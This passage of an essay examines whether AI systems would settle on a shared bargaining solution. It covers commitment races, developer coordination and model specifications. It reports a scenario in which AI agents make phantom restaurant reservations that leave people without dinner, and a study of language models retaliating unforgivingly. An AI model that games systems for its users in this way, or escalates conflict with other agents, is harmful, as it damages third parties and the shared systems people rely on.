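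The last step would be to repeat the experiment with models trained to maximize their own side's payoff. If these models failed to agree, the earlier agreements probably depended on the models' agreeableness. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) offers a useful template because its supply-chain bargaining design separates the effects of the developer, the model's capability and the prompt.

The results would also need to be compared with results from people. *A metric on solutions of the bargaining problem* (2026) cites experiments by Duffy, Lebeau and Puzzello as some evidence that people prefer something closer to the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution than to the Nash solution. If models trained on human text share that preference, two models could agree with each other and still not use the Nash solution that a developer expected as the default.

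## Would capable AI systems settle on one solution unaided?

When Drescher proposed working on ways to prevent conflict between AI systems, a commenter replied that a superintelligence won't need people to teach it bargaining theory. The commenter argued that people would be trying to outdo it at a task it has every incentive to do well. On this view, if every rational system gains from a shared bargaining solution, capable systems will find one, and nobody needs to work on the problem now.

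This objection assumes only that the systems are good at getting what they want, not that they are fair-minded. A system that keeps ending up in ruinous fights will lose resources to systems that don't. Bargaining skill may also come from the same general reasoning as other skills, so a system that can run a company shouldn't make obvious mistakes in a negotiation. Two very capable systems would also foresee a clash. At the compute site, they could work out that one follows Kalai-Smorodinsky and the other Nash, that both are about to get nothing, and that almost any compromise would be better.

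### Why more skill may not help

DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, accepts part of this. He expects smart agents to avoid catastrophic conflict in most cases, because a wider range of counterparts will accept fair demands than aggressive ones. But he doesn't think this follows from the fact that fighting is wasteful. After a fight, both sides can see a deal that would have been better, but the demand that led to the fight may still have been a good gamble when the agent made it.

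He also doubts that greater capability removes the problem. Better technology for making commitments can solve a Prisoner's Dilemma, but in a bargaining problem the obstacle is the other agent, which may also be getting more capable. If A gets better at holding out for 6.86 and B gets better at holding out for 4, they are no closer to sharing the site.

There is also no single best way to bargain that every capable agent would discover. Stubbornness works well against agents that give way and badly against other stubborn agents, so what counts as skilled bargaining depends on the opponents. Two systems that learned to bargain against different opponents could both be excellent at it and still make incompatible demands.

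Stefan Torges argues in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* (2021) that even a superintelligent Kennedy and a superintelligent Khrushchev could have failed to settle the Cuban Missile Crisis. He compares separately developed AI systems to people from different cultures. In the ultimatum game, average offers usually range from 42% to 48% of the money among Western university students, but they ranged from 25% to 57% across fifteen small-scale societies. Most studies also find that people cooperate less across cultures than within one, though Torges considers this weak evidence because distrust of strangers could explain it.

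### How both sides can lock in 60%

DiGiovanni's June 2026 model describes agents that should find agreement unusually easy, since they can make fully credible commitments and have no secrets about their strength. The model has two phases. In the second, the agents bargain as described earlier, each following a program that it chose beforehand. The first phase ends when each agent has committed to a single program and both know which ones they are. Until then, an agent can do any of the following:

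- commit to a program, or to a limit on its choice of program, such as never accepting less than half
- open or close a channel that tells it what the other has committed to
- prepare, by thinking longer or developing better ways to make commitments

A program's demand can depend on what the other program would do. For example, A's program might demand everything if it can prove that B's program would eventually give in, and otherwise accept no less than half. It would take the whole resource from a program that always gives in, while two copies of it could settle for half each.

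Suppose A can demand 40%, 50% or 60%, and a fight would leave each side with the equivalent of 10%. A thinks there is a 70% chance that B will demand 40% and a 30% chance that B will demand 60%.

| A demands | A gets if B demands 40% | A gets if B demands 60% | A's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 50% | 50% | 10% | 38% |
| 60% | 60% | 10% | 45% |

A's best choice is to lock in 60%. If B has the same beliefs about A, it also locks in 60%, and both end up with 10%. Both calculated correctly but were unlucky in the opponent they faced.

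More accurate beliefs about each other's demands would make clashes between AI systems rarer without eliminating them. Suppose that two systems dividing a resource get nothing if their demands add up to more than 100%. Suppose also that two thirds of systems demand 40%, the rest demand 60%, and every system knows this. Either demand then yields 40% on average, so no system has a reason to change. Systems would still clash in about 11% of their meetings.

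### Looking before committing

B could try to solve this by finding out what A has committed to before choosing its own program, but DiGiovanni explains in *Taboo “equilibrium”* (2026) why B might decline to look. Suppose A has registered its program on a server that both trust. A can include a clause that demands more if B checks the server before committing, because an agent that checks is probably planning to adapt to what it finds. If A can't write such a clause, it can wait until B has looked and then lock in a high demand.

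In the example, B might expect to get 40% by looking first and giving way to a demand of 60%. Given B's beliefs, committing blindly is worth 45% on average. Looking removes the risk of a fight but gets B a worse deal, so B may prefer not to look.

B could instead commit blindly to a program that lowers its demand whenever the two demands would otherwise clash. But A can write a program that demands more from any such program. Conditional commitments therefore don't guarantee agreement, because each side can demand more when the other is trying to be accommodating. The renegotiation programs used in safe Pareto improvements are an exception, since they withhold their benefits from a counterpart that raises its demands in response.

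An agent may even have reason to block information it could get without effort. Suppose A wants to adopt a sophisticated program but can't yet prove that it will follow the program. In the meantime, B might lock in a high demand, hoping that A will adapt. If A visibly blocks information about B's demand, B can't influence A this way and has less reason to try. But B can block information about A for the same reason, and then both commit without knowing what the other has done.

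### Can similar minds coordinate without looking?

Some decision theories tell an agent to treat its own choice as evidence of what similar agents will choose. If A and B reasoned in exactly the same way, each could conclude that making a fair demand ensures that the other will too. DiGiovanni replies that two agents with the same decision theory might still model the dispute differently, notice different facts about each other, or have different evidence. He expects rational agents to form several clusters, where similarity alone lets an agent accurately predict only the others in its own cluster.

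Another suggestion is to make the systems *updateless*, so that they act on the policy they would have chosen before learning anything that weakens their bargaining position. This can correct a careless commitment. If A follows Kalai-Smorodinsky only because it had never considered the Nash solution, it can work out what a wiser version of its earlier self would have done and switch. But DiGiovanni points out that two updateless agents may each deliberately ignore the other's demand, which puts them back in a game of chicken.

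He has a similar reply to schemes like Yudkowsky's for sometimes rejecting unfair deals. Such a scheme prevents conflict if nearly everyone uses it, or if the other side adjusts its demands in response. But an agent that fixes its own policy to avoid exploitation can't be confident that its counterpart will adjust instead of doing the same.

These arguments show only that capable agents might fail to coordinate. DiGiovanni says he isn't claiming such failures are inevitable. His model also leaves out reputation, because only two agents interact at a time. In a larger population, fewer systems might be willing to deal with one that punished others for looking.

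In the model, negotiations also fail more abruptly than they have to. A commenter on DiGiovanni's post proposed graduated penalties. Each side destroys whatever the other takes beyond the share it was willing to concede, plus half a percentage point for every point by which its own final share falls short of its demand. If both demand 51%, each ends up with 47%. If both demand 60%, each ends up with 20%. Without the extra penalty, an agent would only trim excessive shares, so its opponent could try for 70% without risking a loss. Narrowly missing an agreement would do little damage under this scheme, but both sides would have to adopt it and carry out the destruction it requires.

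### Why not assume an equilibrium?

Much of bargaining theory assumes that the parties reach a Nash equilibrium. Two systems that both commit to demanding 60% are not in equilibrium, since either would have done better by demanding 40%. If advanced AI systems always reached an equilibrium in which their demands were compatible, the objection would be mostly right.

DiGiovanni thinks this is too much to expect. The systems could use a huge range of conditional programs, so each will be uncertain about which one the other has chosen. They also have a reason to remain uncertain, because a system that learned enough to make the best reply might end up in an equilibrium that favors the other side. Standard models of private information don't fully address this problem, because they represent uncertainty about facts such as a party's strength or payoffs, not about the strategy it has chosen.

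Economists have shown that, under certain conditions, rational players who interact repeatedly learn from experience to play an equilibrium. But B's past behavior may be a poor guide to a dispute with much higher stakes, especially since B has been revising its view of other agents all along, and A has no obviously correct way to extrapolate. DiGiovanni therefore recommends studying what AI systems would plausibly believe about each other and what demands they would make given those beliefs.

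This is a good argument about rare, high-stakes disputes, such as a first confrontation between two national AI projects, but it is less convincing about everyday ones. Systems that divide computing time thousands of times a day would get plenty of feedback about each other's demands, and a failed deal would do them little harm. They might well settle into a custom, as the populations do in Young's model of landlords and tenants. It is uncertain whether such a custom would carry over to high-stakes disputes.

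### Training for a world that doesn't react

Another reply to the objection concerns how developers train AI systems. In *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) call an approach to AI design *solipsistic* if it treats the world as something that won't respond to the system. They argue that the usual methods are solipsistic because developers train models on fixed text, refine them against a fixed measure of quality and evaluate them on fixed tests.

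In one imagined scenario, AI systems in San Francisco make phantom reservations to improve their users' chances of getting a table. The restaurants' systems respond by overbooking, and pricing systems react to the apparent demand. Each system does its job well, but hundreds of people can't get dinner while tables stand empty.

Trivedi and colleagues use a standard model of decision-making to describe the underlying problem. Let *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) be the probability that action *a* moves the world from state *s* to state *s*′. Solipsistic training treats *P* as fixed. After deployment, the probability also depends on the system's policy *π*, because people, institutions and other AI systems observe that policy and adapt to it. The more aggressively a system exploits a regularity in its training data, the more reason others have to change the behavior that produced the regularity.

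They consider the reply that a sufficiently capable system could learn to predict these reactions. One difficulty is that the reactions depend on what others expect the system to do, so A's model of B must include B's model of A, which includes B's model of A's model of B, and so on. A has to stop somewhere, and at that point it is again treating B as fixed. Trivedi and colleagues compare this to financial markets, where traders make a good forecast less accurate by acting on it. They also cite a 2025 study in which language models retaliated unforgivingly in repeated social dilemmas and failed to coordinate in games that required it.

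The comparison with markets is limited because traders who can't reliably predict prices still agree on an enormous number of trades. Similarly, two bargainers don't need to predict everything the other might do if they can find one deal both will accept. The paper also argues for a research direction rather than reporting new experiments, and it doesn't compare bargaining solutions. The restaurant example is mostly a social dilemma.

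Competition would not necessarily eliminate bad bargainers, even if they lose resources. Trivedi and colleagues argue that competition favors cooperation only if the same partners meet repeatedly and recognize each other, and if selection works before too much damage accumulates. AI systems may be anonymous, their developers may retrain them between meetings, and a sufficiently destructive first conflict would leave no time for selection.

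### Putting a rule in the training data

Drescher suggested in *Why are we so complacent about AI hell?* that people could put a common rule into the training data, since AI systems might not converge on their own. She replied to a commenter that powerful systems will probably be advanced successors of models like GPT-4, and will make about as many mistakes as today's large security agencies, though different ones. Such systems might learn a bargaining rule in training and apply it without reflecting on it.

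She proposes choosing the right bargaining solution, or even a random one, and training enough systems to use it that later systems will treat it as the focal point. She guesses this might take more than a third of systems, or perhaps only the most prominent projects. She thinks the opportunity will end when companies finalize the training data for the systems that eventually become dominant.

The compute site gives a rough test of her guess. Suppose that A and B must name the same deal, and that every system follows either Nash or Kalai-Smorodinsky. If *p* is the share of systems that follow Nash, A expects 6*p* from following Nash and 6.86(1 − *p*) from following Kalai-Smorodinsky, so it should follow Nash only if *p* is above 53%. For B, the threshold is 46%. A third of systems would therefore be too few to make Nash the better choice if the rest all followed the same rival, but could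 be enough if the rest were split among many rules.

Choosing a rule at random can be reasonable if all the candidates benefit both sides. At this site, both systems would do far better under either the Nash or the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution than in a clash. The utilitarian solution would be a bad candidate because it gives B nothing.

A shared rule might also survive the systems' later reflection better than human values would. Even if A came to think that the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution was fairer than the Nash solution, it would still have a reason to follow Nash as long as it expected B to. Similarly, drivers in the United States keep to the right without believing that the right is better.

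Adding another explanation of the Nash solution to training data would probably change little, because the data already describes many bargaining solutions and a system can read about a rule without adopting it. Systems would have to conclude from the data that others will use the Nash solution, and developers would have to train or instruct them to use it too. Other groups could also add material favoring a different rule.

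### Could developers agree more easily?

Torges thinks developers are in a better position to coordinate than the systems they build, partly because developers know less. A developer today probably can't tell which bargaining solution will favor its future system, but it knows that a catastrophic conflict would be bad.

Suppose two developers expect their systems to contest the compute site, but neither knows whose system will be in A's position. If both arrangements are equally likely, each developer expects 5 from the Nash solution, about 5.14 from Kalai-Smorodinsky and 0 from a clash. They rank the outcomes in the same order, so they have no reason to disagree. Now suppose they learn that the first developer's system has an 80% chance of being in A's position.

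| | Nash | Kalai-Smorodinsky |
|---|---|---|
| First developer expects | 5.60 | 6.17 |
| Second developer expects | 4.40 | 4.11 |

They now prefer different rules, and the choice has become a bargaining problem again.

Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* makes a related case for early deals between great powers. In its scenario, set before an intelligence explosion (a period of very rapid AI progress), the United States and China each think they have an even chance of coming out ahead. If both dislike risk, they can gain by agreeing to share resources before they know who will lead. Once one side is clearly ahead, it has less reason to share. For example, a power that values resources by their square root would prefer any guaranteed share above 25% to an even chance of everything or nothing. Any split between 25% and 75% would then suit both, and half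 each is an obvious choice because their positions are equal.

Torges adds that people tend to fear losses more than they value equal gains, and to be insensitive to how much they might win. Both tendencies make them more willing to accept a safe compromise. People may also not know which deals are efficient, and this encourages them to explore options together instead of holding out for the best point on the Pareto frontier.

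### Compatible systems or a joint one

To prevent conflict, developers could either make their systems compatible or build one system together. They probably couldn't insert a bargaining rule directly into a neural network, so Torges expects compatibility to depend on matching rewards, training environments or written guidelines. A joint system would prevent conflict between the participants' systems more reliably, because there would be only one. It would also reduce the pressure to race, but the developers would have to agree on its goals and how to divide its ownership.

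Torges prefers a joint system on altruistic grounds but thinks developers may find separate, compatible systems easier to arrange. Combining two organizations takes a lot of management. An agreement on compatibility needs little outside enforcement, because a developer that breaks it risks a clash that hurts its own system too. Organizations often agree on technical standards, but he knows of no case in which they merged just to solve a coordination problem. CERN and Concorde were joint projects mainly because of their cost. He is more optimistic about a joint system if there are only a few private developers and they care about the enormous stakes.

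The claim that compatibility is self-enforcing is strongest when the systems meet once and neither is willing to give way. If they meet repeatedly, a developer might accept some failed deals now to try to move everyone to a rule that suits it better, as Torges acknowledges. This incentive could be especially strong for companies that release a new model every few months, since each release is a chance to try a tougher demand.

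### Writing bargaining norms into a model specification

A developer could also publish its system's approach to bargaining in a *model specification*, a document that sets out how its models should behave. DiGiovanni gives strong norms of impartiality in an auditable specification as an example of a partial commitment. Such a norm limits which programs a system may choose but leaves the final choice until later.

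But impartiality would not be enough to prevent the clash at the compute site, because more than one bargaining solution is impartial. A specification that required impartiality would stop a system from changing its principles whenever it changed sides, but the system could still demand 6.86 from a counterpart that insisted on 4.

A more useful specification would include a specific bargaining solution, a method for calculating the disagreement point (including whether threats count), and instructions for when the system's counterpart follows a different rule. Other developers would also need a way to check that the system behaved as described, since some agents in the 2021 experiments did not learn the intended rule.

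Developers could test for such failures by letting their systems bargain with each other before release. Torges suggests tournaments between companies' systems, or a requirement to test each new system against existing ones in a closed environment. This requirement might lead later developers to adapt to whichever system came first. It would also give companies a reason to hurry, because the first to release could choose the bargaining rule.

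### The risks of acting early

A common rule could be a poor one. If developers adopted the standard Nash solution without deciding how to treat threats, they would reward systems for finding new ways to harm each other. The rule would become harder to replace as more systems followed it, because a system that switched alone would risk clashing with the others. Trivedi and colleagues warn more generally that deployed AI can push a society into a bad equilibrium that is difficult or impossible to leave.

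A developer that acts alone might also make its system exploitable. The simplest way to avoid conflict is to build a system that accepts any efficient deal, but in B's position at the compute site, such a system would accept sole use by A. Torges doubts that developers would tolerate this. Even announcing that a system will compromise after a clash could invite higher demands, for the same reason that B was reluctant to look at A's program. Announcing a firm rule avoids that weakness and may lead others to adapt, but it causes a clash with anyone who has already announced a different firm rule.

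Developers might also fail to agree, just as their systems would. Agreement is easier while companies don't know which of them is ahead or which rules suit their products, but they will learn both. Waiting, however, would give researchers time to discover which rules work badly. Developers will therefore probably find it easiest to agree on a rule before there is enough evidence to choose the best one.

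One compromise is to make limited commitments first. Developers could agree now to test new systems against each other before release, and that their systems will not change principles to suit their side. They could choose the bargaining solution later, by a procedure agreed in advance. This would leave time to find flaws in the possible solutions, but each developer would have to keep its word after learning which solution the procedure was likely to select.
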